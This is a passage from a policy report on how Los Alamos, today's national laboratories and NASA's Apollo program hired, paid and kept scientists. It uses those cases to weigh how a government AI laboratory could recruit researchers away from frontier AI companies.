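Bacher joined, but he told Oppenheimer to treat his acceptance letter as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. He later ran one of its main divisions. Rabi visited as a consultant but stayed at MIT, partly because he thought radar mattered more to the war and disliked the idea that physics should culminate in such a weapon.

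The Army never carried out the second part of the plan because, according to Hawkins and colleagues, the difficulties it had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. The prospect of losing Bacher and perhaps others in the middle of the work probably also mattered.

### The University of California as employer

The scientists worked for the University of California under a contract with the Army that took effect on January 1, 1943. The university already ran a Navy research laboratory with about 600 employees in San Diego for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that paid for much wartime research. The contract kept the scientists out of both the Army and the civil service. This arrangement was the origin of the contractor-run weapons laboratory, a model that American national laboratories still use.

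Los Alamos paid many recruits on a principle it called "no loss no gain", matching their previous pay. Professors' salaries normally covered ten months, so the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of their old salary for a full year. A professor who had earned $3,000 for the academic year would have received $3,600. It paid most of the younger scientists on the OSRD scale, which depended on their degrees and the years since they earned them.

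These rules made it cheap to hire people but caused resentment. Scientists from industry earned more than equally able scientists from universities. Technicians without degrees, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than young scientists who ranked above them. Salaries above $400 a month, roughly $90,000 a year in today's money, were almost frozen until 1945.

The university employed the laboratory's staff, but its officers took almost no part in running the laboratory, and security rules kept them out of policy discussions. An Army contracting officer in Los Angeles could veto pay decisions. The laboratory proposed a system of raises in June 1943 but did not get approval until February 1944. Until then, it could not promote staff systematically. C. D. Shane became personnel director in 1944 on condition that he have reasonable freedom over salaries. The dispute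 over salaries was still unsettled when the war ended, and he resigned.

The contractor therefore gave Los Alamos a civilian, academic character but did not free it from government pay controls. From September 1944, however, the laboratory gave staff on leave from universities six-month contracts, which would run until the next academic year began if the project ended early. They could then stay without worrying about suddenly losing their pay.

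Research contractors, which were mostly universities, were more generous. According to the Manhattan District, their staff probably got larger raises than any other group of employees. The raises made up for lost academic privileges and brought staff pay closer to that of scientists in industry. The District often thought the scientists were asking for too much, but it paid because the project could not succeed without them.

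All of this was still inexpensive. In June 1945 Los Alamos paid its salaried civilians about $175,000 and its hourly workers about $130,000. At that rate, the payroll was about $3.7 million a year, or somewhat under $70 million in today's money. That is about 4% of the $1.7 billion estimated earlier for 500 AI researchers at market rates. A "no loss no gain" rule would save little money now, because the government would have to match what the AI companies pay.

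### Deferment, the draft and the Special Engineer Detachment

In May 1945 the average age of scientists at Los Alamos was 29, so most of the men were young enough for the Army to draft. The laboratory had to ask draft boards to defer these men without revealing their work. The Manhattan District screened its contractors' deferment requests and sent doubtful cases to panels of Army officers. This strictness helped its credibility. In June 1945 the national draft authorities compared 16 government agencies and judged the District the best at supporting only deserving cases.

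Draft deferments probably helped the laboratory keep people as well as hire them, because a young man who left for less essential work risked being drafted. In February 1944, however, the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. Los Alamos had a small, highly trained group of men that age, and the Army drafted them and assigned them back to the laboratory as soldiers.

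Los Alamos would have preferred civilians, but the draft was taking the young technical people it needed, so it used soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit for men with technical training. In late 1943 the Army also began offering the laboratory graduates of the Army's college training program. In May 1945, 29% of the detachment's men at Los Alamos had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. By July, half the laboratory's staff were in uniform.

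Conscription let the laboratory get people without persuading them, but it made them harder to manage. The detachment's men worked beside civilians who had family housing and more freedom. Many research groups worked long and irregular hours, which clashed with barracks duties. Promotion was the only material reward the laboratory could offer them, and for several months nobody settled how promotions should work.

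The government controlled the movement of civilian workers too. Under the wartime manpower rules, a worker who left while his employer still needed him could be denied a certificate of availability, and without one he was in principle kept out of other jobs for 60 days. The government also forced other war contractors to release machinists to the Manhattan Project. These powers helped Oak Ridge and Hanford more than Los Alamos, but they reduced competition for workers everywhere.

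### The British Mission

Britain had its own atomic bomb project but too few available physicists and factories for a large program. After President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed to cooperate more closely, a joint committee moved many British scientists to American laboratories. Otto Frisch and Ernest Titterton were the first to reach Los Alamos, in December 1943.

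The British mission at Los Alamos had about 19 scientists, including seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists and five explosives specialists. The laboratory considered keeping them together under their leader, James Chadwick, but instead spread them across nearly all its divisions. British consultants also supplied knowledge that the Americans lacked. Most of the laboratory's staff were nuclear physicists with little experience with fluids and shock waves, and one of the consultants, Geoffrey Taylor, gave them much of their physical understanding of how the bomb's explosives would compress its core.

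This was an unusually good way for the United States to recruit, because an allied government chose and sent the scientists and had no commercial reason to hold them back. Most frontier AI researchers work for companies, so an allied government today would have far fewer to lend.

### Clearing foreign-born scientists

Many of the most important people at Los Alamos were immigrants or refugees. Bethe was German and Teller Hungarian by birth, and Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè were not yet US citizens when the laboratory opened. The Army's formal clearance process was slow, so in September 1943 the laboratory got approval to supplement it by having staff vouch for one another's loyalty. That was practical because physicists were a small community and many had worked together for years.

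Groves sometimes overruled his own security officers. They did not want to clear Oppenheimer, who had close ties to Communists, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to do it because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Oppenheimer also recruited David Hawkins, a philosopher who had left the Communist Party in 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Hawkins helped administer security for the laboratory's staff and later wrote its official wartime history.

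Some of these judgments were mistaken, but they let the project use people whom a stricter system would have excluded. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British Mission, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Groves had relied on British assurances about him. Two Americans at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviets, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped only some of the spying, and it would have kept Fermi out of the laboratory.

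### Housing and families

Civilian scientists could bring their families to Los Alamos, which made it easier to recruit people for an indefinite stay. The laboratory and the Army set up free schools, a hospital and a nursery school that allowed some mothers to work. Residents elected a council to advise on community matters.

At first, families crowded into ranches around Santa Fe, and staff were often stranded when cars broke down on the road to the site. The planners had expected about 100 scientists, but the laboratory's workforce doubled roughly every nine months. Hawkins and colleagues write that the lack of housing constantly made it harder to hire and keep staff. The laboratory gave priority for housing to people it could not recruit without a house, and paid machinists extra to come without their families.

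Soldiers could not have family housing, which was one of many causes of hostility between them and civilians, according to Truslow (1973), *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y*. Security rules also kept their wives out of Santa Fe. In an appendix to Truslow's history, Edward Wilder, a junior naval officer, recalls being told that his wife could not live within 100 miles of the site. She came anyway in June 1944. They lived in a nearby national monument until the war ended, and went out every Sunday so that security officers would not notice them.

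### Compartmentalization and the colloquium

Groves wanted people to know only what they needed for their own task, a rule called compartmentalization. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. The rule made sense from that position because it meant a leak from one part would reveal little about the rest.

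The scientists strongly opposed restricting information inside the laboratory. Many had worked on other war projects and were convinced that such restrictions did harm. Bomb design also needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems that nobody could predict. The scientists and the Army settled on free discussion inside the laboratory and very strict isolation from the outside world. The Groves–Conant letter made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilians, so the Army could not control what they told one another.

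The most visible result was a weekly colloquium for everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Speakers left out some figures and details of military use, but the Army still saw the meeting as the greatest risk to secrecy inside the laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium was hard to justify on technical grounds alone, but they valued it for keeping up a sense of common effort and responsibility. At one colloquium in July 1943, Oppenheimer read out a letter from Roosevelt thanking the scientists for accepting danger and personal sacrifice.

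It is hard to prove that the colloquium kept anyone from leaving, but the contrast with the rest of the project offers some evidence that it did. At Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Manhattan District could not tell workers what they were making, and it complained that secrecy kept it from citing the project's importance to persuade them to stay. But low turnover among scientists may also reflect their interest in the physics, and plant workers had many other reasons to leave.

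In return for free discussion, the staff accepted severe limits on their private lives. Until the fall of 1944 they could not travel beyond the local area or meet outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Starting in December 1943, censors read their mail.

Compartmentalization still applied between sites and caused delays. Los Alamos could discuss only certain subjects with Chicago, and only through named people. In 1943 the Los Alamos governing board complained that it could not schedule bomb research sensibly because it knew so little about when the uranium and plutonium would arrive.

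### Staff numbers and departures

The table below shows how the laboratory grew. The staff figures for 1943 and 1944 are rough estimates, calculated backward from the 1945 count using the nine-month doubling time. The number of residents includes families, guards and construction workers.

| Year | Laboratory staff | Residents | Special Engineer Detachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | About 560 in November | About 1,500 in January, mostly builders | Formed in October |
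| 1944 | About 1,100 in August | 5,675 in December | Growing quickly |
| 1945 | 2,231 in May | About 8,200 | 1,055 in May; 1,823 in October |
| 1946 | Planned to fall to a third of the wartime level | About 10,000 in December | 403 in June; about 800 in December |

Hawkins and colleagues break down departures up to June 1945 by occupation but not by year. They report that scientists made up a very small share of those who left, while skilled workers such as machinists made up a relatively large one, and they attribute this partly to a difference in motivation.

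The early departures included several administrators. Edward Condon, a physicist who had come to help Oppenheimer run the laboratory, left in May 1943 after objecting to the security rules. The first personnel director went back to his university after a year.

The best-known scientist to leave was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British Mission. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 he learned from Chadwick that the Germans had given up, and he returned to Britain at the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist who left on moral grounds. Most of the others stayed even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when the first test was two months away and the war with Japan continued.

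### After the war

The laboratory lost most of its leaders within months of Japan's surrender. Oppenheimer stepped down as director in October 1945. All eight people who led or jointly led the laboratory's seven technical divisions at the end of the war had left by February 8, 1946.

Some scientists thought the laboratory should close or give up weapons. Many others had better offers, because universities wanted to rebuild their science departments and the bomb had made physicists famous. Universities and companies offered them much higher salaries. The soldiers mostly wanted to go home, and the detachment lost more than three-quarters of its men between October 1945 and June 1946. A severe water shortage that winter drove more people away.

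Norris Bradbury, a physicist who had worked on the bomb's explosives, agreed to direct the laboratory for six months. In October 1945 he announced that it would stay at Los Alamos, continue weapons research and accept a smaller staff. Its successes in rebuilding came mostly from promoting experienced staff to run the divisions. The laboratory introduced a new pay scale in February 1946, hired former staff as consultants and offered courses for young scientists whose education the war had interrupted.

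Bradbury's most effective step may have been to set a deadline for paid travel home. The laboratory had promised to cover the trip whenever people left, so they could put off deciding whether to stay. In May 1946 it announced that the offer would end on September 1. This forced people to choose, and those who remained were committed to the laboratory. The deadline was an easy way to find out who wanted to stay, but it worked only because the laboratory could accept losing the rest.

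### Why people came and stayed

The declared war mattered greatly because it gave scientists a reason to accept isolation and gave the government the draft and labor controls. Fear of a German bomb was a particularly strong motive for European refugees. After Japan surrendered, Los Alamos still had interesting problems, famous colleagues and expensive equipment, but people left in large numbers.

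Alternative jobs also paid little compared with AI jobs today. Federal rules limited wages across the economy, and scientists who left universities for Los Alamos did not give up millions of dollars in unvested shares. Once universities and companies could compete freely for physicists, the laboratory had to raise its pay.

Finally, most of the experts already worked for universities, which could grant them leave and take them back later. An AI company that lent its best researchers to a state laboratory might lose a product and strengthen a commercial rival, risks that universities did not face when they lent physicists to the Army. A peacetime AI program would therefore face conditions closer to Bradbury's in 1946 than to Oppenheimer's in 1943, and it might lack the experienced deputies whom Bradbury could promote.

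## National laboratories and federally funded research centers as employers

Los Alamos still has the basic arrangement it began with in 1943, in which the government owns the site and pays for the work, and a contractor employs the scientists. The contractor is now Triad National Security, which belongs to the research nonprofit Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. Its employees are not civil servants, so federal pay scales and hiring procedures do not apply to them.

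Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which do long-term work for the government under contract. Other FFRDCs do policy analysis or engineering. RAND and the nonprofit MITRE each run several, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Pentagon.

At the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees in 2024, according to GAO. The agency sets goals and pays each contractor a fee that depends on its performance. In fiscal year 2025, the contractor at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California, earned 91% of the available fee, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

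A state AI program could use the same contractor model, but it would still need federal overseers, because the law reserves some decisions, such as awarding a contract, for officials. Those overseers may be hard to find. NNSA's administrator told Congress in 2023 that the agency had few applicants for its own federal posts and high attrition.

### Who approves salaries

The contractors that run Energy Department laboratories set most individual salaries. Under a procurement rule, *Compensation for personal services*, the department approves each contractor's pay policies and the total amount for raises. It reviews an individual's pay only above a threshold chosen by the contracting officer, the federal official in charge of the contract.

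In *Approval Procedures for FY 2025 Contractor Compensation Increase Plans*, Gonzalez (2024) told contracting officers to expect raises of about 3.8% and to judge pay mainly by market data from similar companies. Laboratories can aim above the market median for people with critical skills. Department managers may consider attrition and rejected offers when deciding what the mission needs, but these do not count as evidence that higher pay is reasonable. A laboratory that lost its AI team to OpenAI would therefore have to show what OpenAI pays, and a salary survey would leave out the equity it grants employees.

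The same problem could arise at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Under the University of California's contract for the lab, the contracting officer is to consider market data on "total-cash compensation", which excludes shares, when reviewing salaries.

Los Alamos can pay a new employee a signing bonus of up to 20% of base pay or $25,000, whichever is less, and needs federal approval for any salary above the range for the job. In January 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) raised the laboratory's limit on incentive pay from 2% to 3% of total salaries. Retention pay for people with critical or scarce skills has a separate limit of 2.5%.

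The retention limit could cover large raises for a small group of AI researchers. AI Engineer's online profile *Los Alamos National Laboratory* puts the lab's salaries at $2.04 billion in fiscal year 2025, which would make the retention pool about $51 million. Raising the pay of 40 AI researchers from $260,800, the most Los Alamos advertised for a senior AI scientist in 2025, to $695,000 would cost about $17 million a year, or a third of the pool. However, other employees, including nuclear safety specialists and construction staff, already draw on this money.

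RAND, MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute are outside the Energy Department's system. Each employer sets its own salaries, and the sponsoring agency decides which costs to reimburse. Auditors can challenge pay they consider unreasonable. RAND also receives money from foundations, so in principle it could supplement some salaries without charging the government.

### The ceiling on reimbursable pay

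A 2013 law limits how much of any contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. In *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, Shire and Buchanan (2026), who work for a consulting firm, put the 2026 limit at $695,000. They calculated it from the formula in the law because the government had not yet published its own figure. The last official figure they had was $671,000 for 2025, which the Defense Contract Audit Agency had told its auditors to use.

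The ceiling covers salary, bonuses, deferred pay and the employer's contributions to defined contribution pension plans, under the definition of compensation in the Federal Register (2013). A contractor therefore could not avoid the ceiling by promising a researcher a large cash payment after four years.

Contractors can legally pay more than the ceiling, but they must cover the excess themselves. If a laboratory paid 500 researchers $1.5 million a year each, the earlier estimate for a typical company package, the government would reimburse at most $348 million of the $750 million. The contractor would have to cover the other $400 million or so. By comparison, the largest part of the fee that Livermore's contractor could earn in 2025 was $20.4 million.

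The law also lets the head of an agency make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs. This may be the most useful provision for a state AI laboratory, because it has no fixed limit on the number of people or the amount reimbursed. The energy secretary could in theory reimburse a $1.5 million salary without asking Congress for a new pay authority, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Doing this for hundreds of people would stretch the requirement that exceptions be narrow.

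### What laboratories pay AI staff

Pay for AI jobs is far below the ceiling. The table compares advertised pay at the laboratories with federal limits and one company's advertised salary.

| Job or limit | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, senior AI research scientist (2025) | $150,300 to $260,800 |
| Livermore, AI operations lead (February 2026) | $227,430 to $288,396 |
| Livermore, job involving AI search tools | $175,530 to $222,564 |
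| Top of the main federal pay scale (2025) | $195,200 |
| Default limit for critical position pay (2026) | $253,100 |
| Pentagon's highly qualified experts (2026) | About $290,000 in total |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team researcher | $320,000 to $850,000, plus shares |

The Los Alamos range is from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)*. The higher Livermore range is from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI Operations Lead* (2026), and the lower one is from the laboratory's advertisement for someone familiar with semantic search, which finds text by its meaning.

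The laboratories can pay more than the main federal scale, but their highest advertised salary is about what the Pentagon could already pay an outside expert. Staff interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists often described the laboratories as a compromise, with better pay than government and more security and better work-life balance than industry. Some worried about weaker pensions, which vary by contractor. The compromise may suit a physicist who uses AI, but it is less likely to attract someone who can get $500,000 and shares from Anthropic.

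### Staff numbers and departures

None of the four laboratories most relevant to AI seems to publish how many AI researchers it employs or how many leave. The available figures mostly cover the whole workforce.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had 9,340 employees on October 1, 2025, including interns and students, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Its full-time workforce has settled at about 8,800 after rapid growth early in the decade, and about 70% of the staff have been there ten years or less (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory can therefore hire on a large scale, but most of its staff work in fields other than AI, such as lasers, weapons and materials.

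Los Alamos had 16,487 regular employees in fiscal year 2025, according to AI Engineer. The laboratory says more than 100 of its data scientists are working on one project to develop AI models for science and national security. Few of them are likely to have trained a frontier model. Its *Los Alamos scientists team up to advance the Lab's AI mission* (2026) describes a significant increase in resources for AI projects.

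In May 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was also advertising for a scientist to work on reinforcement learning for "self-improving models" (*Research Scientist, Large-Scale Data Science and Learning*, 2026). The work is close to what frontier companies do, but the advertisement doesn't show whether the laboratory filled the job. There seem to be no public figures on AI hiring or departures at Argonne, near Chicago.

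The best evidence on departures is from early 2024. Los Alamos hired 2,500 people in 2023, and its normal turnover was about 800 a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. If turnover is still about 800, roughly 5% of the workforce leaves each year. The director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, said that people were leaving disproportionately between their third and seventh years. A downturn in the technology industry and federal permission to raise pay had helped the weapons laboratories hire, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), but in late 2026 the AI job market is strong.

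Changing the contractor can also drive staff away. Departures from Los Alamos rose sharply in fiscal year 2018, when Triad replaced the previous contractor, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL Regular Employee Population and Demographics* (2022). NNSA has since extended Livermore's contract without competition, partly to spread out future competitions.

Contractor staff do not have secure jobs either. In 2025 the director of Berkeley Lab told staff that the proposed federal budget made layoffs unavoidable, according to E&E News' *'Unavoidable' layoffs coming to DOE lab*.

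### An existing laboratory or a new one

An existing laboratory could start hiring AI researchers almost at once, because it already has a contract, a payroll and security staff. A new FFRDC would take longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced plans for a cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE in September 2014. A president could probably speed this up, but the new center would also need buildings, managers and computers.

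Existing laboratories also have staff with security clearances and places to do classified work, but new AI recruits would still need their own clearances, and secure offices are already scarce. Livermore wants a building with classified workstations for about 800 people, which it describes as critically needed. The Energy Department formally approved the need for it only in January 2025, and the project then moved to conceptual design.

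Livermore has the best location for recruiting from AI companies because it is within commuting distance of parts of Silicon Valley. Los Alamos is an isolated town with a housing shortage, and Sandia's director blamed schools, crime and health care for some of the departures from Albuquerque. A new laboratory could open in San Francisco so that researchers would not have to move, but it would be surrounded by companies trying to hire them.

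The laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but much of that capacity has other uses. Livermore's El Capitan, ranked first in the world in June 2025, moved to a classified network in March 2025 to support nuclear weapons work. *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) reports that Los Alamos's Venado has 2,500 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. Frontier companies use far more. Anthropic's training and other internal computing costs about $12 billion a year, more than three times Livermore's entire funding of $3.7 billion.

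Congress has provided $150 million through 2026 for the national laboratories to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. That would pay for less than five days of Anthropic's computing. Pruet, who directed the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Dickman that companies were so far ahead that partnering with them was "the only possible path".

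The laboratories' mission also differs from that of a frontier company. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's main AI program, aims to speed up science by combining the laboratories' data and computers with AI. In January 2026 the department asked for ideas on finding talent for the program. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) lists 13 questions, mostly about training students and forming partnerships, and none about pay. Some of the roughly 270 respondents suggested joint appointments and rotating residencies, which could bring in company researchers for short periods. But the department's main goal is to train 100,000 scientists and engineers over a decade, and it is not trying to hire the few hundred people who lead frontier training runs.

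A new laboratory could have one purpose and set its pay rules to suit it. Its managers would not have to explain to thousands of weapons scientists why their AI colleagues earned five times as much. But for a program that needed only a few dozen model testers, an existing center would probably be good enough and much quicker.

### Does this route solve the pay problem?

One argument for the contractor route is that it avoids the federal limits on pay. The ceiling on reimbursement is nearly three times the default limit for critical position pay, and the government-wide cap of 800 posts does not apply. At $695,000 each, 50 testers would cost about $35 million a year.

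The criminal laws on officials' conflicts of interest do not apply to contractor staff. A researcher with $4 million of Anthropic shares could join an FFRDC without selling them, and her shares could continue to vest if Anthropic gave her leave. The FFRDC has its own duty to avoid conflicts of interest, so it should keep her away from tests of Anthropic's models and probably those of Anthropic's competitors. But she could do other work, and nobody would have to settle whether her shares were illegal pay for government service.

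The contractor route raises the pay ceiling, but not to the level of company pay. Over four years, a researcher at the ceiling would receive $2.78 million, including pension contributions, compared with $6 million in the earlier example of a company job with $4 million in shares. The company job would still pay more unless the shares lost over 80% of their value. No laboratory seems to advertise AI jobs that pay close to the ceiling.

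Equity is the hardest part of a company's pay offer to replace. An FFRDC has no shares that could rise in value, and it exists to serve its sponsor, so it could not become a fast-growing AI business. Even companies that offer shares are losing people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines left within a year, and that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. A government laboratory could offer neither that chance nor compensation for a recruit's forfeited unvested shares unless an agency head approved a very large exception.

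The contractor route is therefore much more promising for testers and security specialists than for the forty or so leaders of a state laboratory. It could also help agencies that cannot pay enough themselves. Livermore already places fellows in federal agencies, and an FFRDC could hire a model tester on its own pay scale and lend her to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But the federal conflict-of-interest law would apply to her during the loan, and she might have to sell her shares after all.

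## How NASA staffed Apollo with civil servants and contractors

Most scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories work for contractors, and a much smaller federal staff oversees them. NASA also relied heavily on contractors for Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, but it employed thousands of its own engineers to decide what the contractors should build and to check the results.

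In 1960, NASA decided that its field centers needed enough in-house ability to conceive projects, write technical specifications and supervise the companies that did the work, according to *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976). By fiscal year 1962, 90% of NASA's spending went to outside suppliers.

### Staff numbers from 1958 to 1968

Congress created NASA in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellites. NASA absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal agency with about 8,000 employees that had done most of its research in its own laboratories. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy called for a Moon landing within the decade, and NASA's workforce then grew much faster.

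The table's numbers are approximate, are for the end of June each year, and come from Van Nimmen and colleagues. The count of NASA's own staff includes military officers on loan, who never numbered more than a few hundred.

| Year | NASA's own staff | Contractor workers | Contractor workers per NASA employee | NASA scientists and engineers | Contractor scientists and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
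| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 3.6 | 3,500 | 7,300 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 3.3 | 5,800 | 12,600 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 4.9 | 8,200 | 25,000 |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 7.3 | 11,000 | 48,200 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 10.7 | 12,400 | 68,800 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 11.0 | 13,500 | 72,600 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 10.0 | 14,300 | 77,400 |
| 1967 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 7.5 | 14,500 | 64,800 |
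| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 6.0 | 13,700 | 51,400 |

The contractor numbers are less certain than those for NASA's own employees. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine 1982) gives a total workforce of 420,000 at the beginning of 1966 and 268,000 in 1968, while the table gives about 246,000 for 1968. Both sources show the same rise and fall.

In 1965, NASA employed 8% of the total workforce but 16% of the scientists and engineers. It left most manufacturing to companies and used its limited number of posts largely for technical staff.

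### Where the experienced staff came from

NASA got many of its early experts by taking over whole government teams. The largest after NACA was the Army's rocket group in Huntsville, Alabama, led by the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun. NASA asked for about half of his division in late 1958 and got all of it a year later. The Army transferred 4,256 people to NASA in July 1960, and they became the core of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn rockets. About 200 people came from the Navy's Vanguard satellite project.

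The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California joined NASA in December 1958 on different terms. The Army had owned it and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had run it. NASA took over ownership, but Caltech continued to employ the staff, much as the University of California did at Los Alamos. NASA could therefore use the laboratory's engineers without hiring them as civil servants.

NASA was lucky to get its engineers from Avro Canada. In February 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter jet, and Avro laid off about 14,000 people. NASA hired about 30 of its engineers for the Space Task Group, the team in charge of putting the first Americans into space. The group had roughly 225 scientists and engineers that June, according to NASA figures in *Personnel Growth*, so the Avro engineers made up more than a tenth of them. James Chamberlin, who had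 led the Arrow's technical design, became the first manager of Gemini, the two-person spacecraft program that preceded Apollo. NASA did not have to outbid Avro for these engineers, but a state AI program could hardly count on a frontier company collapsing when the program needs to hire.

The armed forces lent NASA officers who had managed large weapons projects. The best known was General Samuel Phillips of the Air Force, who directed the Apollo program from 1964 to 1969. Under an agreement that President Dwight Eisenhower approved in 1959, officers normally served three years, and NASA reimbursed the services for their pay. The officers did not count toward NASA's limit on civilian staff. The number on loan rose from 77 at the end of 1960 to 323 at the end of 1966.

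Many officers left the military for industry after their time at NASA, and the services complained that they never got their best people back. NASA worried that the military might recall officers for the Vietnam War, so from 1966 it looked for a civilian before asking for an officer.

NASA also had unusual freedom in its ordinary recruiting. From 1962 the Civil Service Commission, then in charge of federal hiring, let it use a special examination for jobs in aerospace technology. NASA staff wrote much of the test, gave it and graded it, so people who understood the work judged the applicants. In the early 1960s, 40% of the scientists and engineers NASA hired came from elsewhere in the federal government and 32% from industry. Two years later, 29% came from government and 41% from industry. Most of NASA's civil servants were permanent employees, unlike recruits to NASA Force, its current fixed-term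 program.

### Excepted posts and their pay

NACA had been losing experienced staff to industry for years. From January 1955 to early 1960, NACA and then NASA lost more than 250 people in the middle and upper grades, who had a median of 11 years' service. Three companies hired 73 of them. The pay gap was small by AI standards, with executives who moved to industry getting a median raise of between $1,000 and $3,000 a year, or roughly $11,000 to $35,000 in today's money.

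In the law that created NASA, Congress let the agency's administrator appoint up to 260 people to "excepted" posts outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay. The salary limit was $19,000, roughly $215,000 today, though as many as ten people could earn up to $21,000. Congress raised the number of posts to 290 in 1960, mainly to accommodate senior people from von Braun's team, and to 425 in October 1961 for the Moon program.

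Just before Congress raised federal salaries in 1962, the usual salary limit for excepted posts was $19,000, only $500 more than the top civil-service grade paid. The posts were more useful because they let the administrator hire quickly, choose salaries and create senior jobs without asking Congress. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, used them to recruit executives and reorganize the agency.

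Webb asked for 750 excepted posts in 1962, and the White House budget office refused. NASA then used a new category of senior research posts, which had no fixed limit but each needed the Civil Service Commission's approval. By the middle of 1966, NASA had just over 700 people in the top three grades or their equivalent. The commission grew less willing to approve more, and in October 1966 it told agencies to show how each new senior post would serve President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society social reforms.

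Excepted posts seldom made up more than 2% of NASA's workforce, but NASA's 425 were more than half of the 800 posts that the whole federal government may now fill with critical position pay. A similar allowance would give a government AI program plenty of posts for overseers and their managers, but at the 1960s pay limits it would do little to attract people from AI companies.

When NACA first received a few higher-paid posts in 1949, its leaders decided to fill them from within. They thought outside recruits would probably be less able than their own research managers, and that paying the newcomers more would cause resignations.

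### Bellcomm and the other engineering contractors

NASA could not always hire enough experts of its own. Apollo needed systems engineers, who work out what each part of a complex project must do so that the parts work together. Robert Seamans, then NASA's third-ranking official, wanted to employ them in the Apollo office, but he later told Levine that NASA had difficulty recruiting people of the right caliber and getting enough posts from the budget office. So NASA asked the telephone company AT&T, which had a famous research laboratory, to set up an organization dedicated to this work.

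In March 1962, AT&T created Bellcomm, a subsidiary that worked only for NASA. Its engineers wrote specifications for the Apollo office, identified what data the program needed from robotic Moon probes and evaluated proposed experiments. Bellcomm built no equipment, so it had no product of its own to promote. The contract cost about $91 million over ten years.

General Electric had a much larger contract to check equipment and help ensure that it worked together reliably. The contract generally barred the company from also supplying major parts for Apollo's rockets or spacecraft. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test in January 1967, NASA hired Boeing to check that the rocket and spacecraft would work together. Boeing was already building the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon landings, so it was less independent than Bellcomm. NASA chose Boeing partly because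 the agency had no time to build up its own staff.

These contractors did useful work. Boeing's engineers, for example, looked for unintended electrical paths in the spacecraft, which the Houston center had wanted to do but lacked the people for. Levine also rejects a critic's charge that Bellcomm in effect made one of Apollo's main design decisions, to have a small lander separate from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. The Space Task Group and many others at NASA favored that plan almost three months before Bellcomm got its contract.

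Still, the arrangement continued after the original need for it had passed. In 1968 and 1969 Bellcomm was helping NASA plan what to do after Apollo, which was much closer to setting policy. The centers also resented the contractors that headquarters sent to check their work. A General Electric official recalled that at Houston, "they considered us Headquarters spies".

### The dispute over support contractors

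NASA also used contractors for routine work at its centers, from computer programming to guard duty. The number of these support workers rose from about 3,500 in June 1962 to almost 34,000 in November 1967, when NASA had about 34,300 civil servants. Contractors' employees often worked beside civil servants for years, and critics asked why they were not federal employees too.

In June 1967 GAO examined contracts at two centers and estimated that using civil servants would have saved 19% at Marshall and 7.4% at the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. That October Leo Pellerzi, the Civil Service Commission's general counsel, concluded that two Goddard contracts were illegal because the contractors' staff worked on NASA's premises, did its regular work and were in effect its employees. In his view, Goddard had created federal jobs outside the civil service.

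NASA replied that it had needed people faster than it could hire them, and that it was better for contractors, rather than NASA, to lay people off when the work ended. It did not base its defense on cost. Webb also told the budget director, who had restricted NASA's staff, that the agency had to use contractors because it had too few staff. This supported some union officials' suspicion that the contracts were a way around staffing limits.

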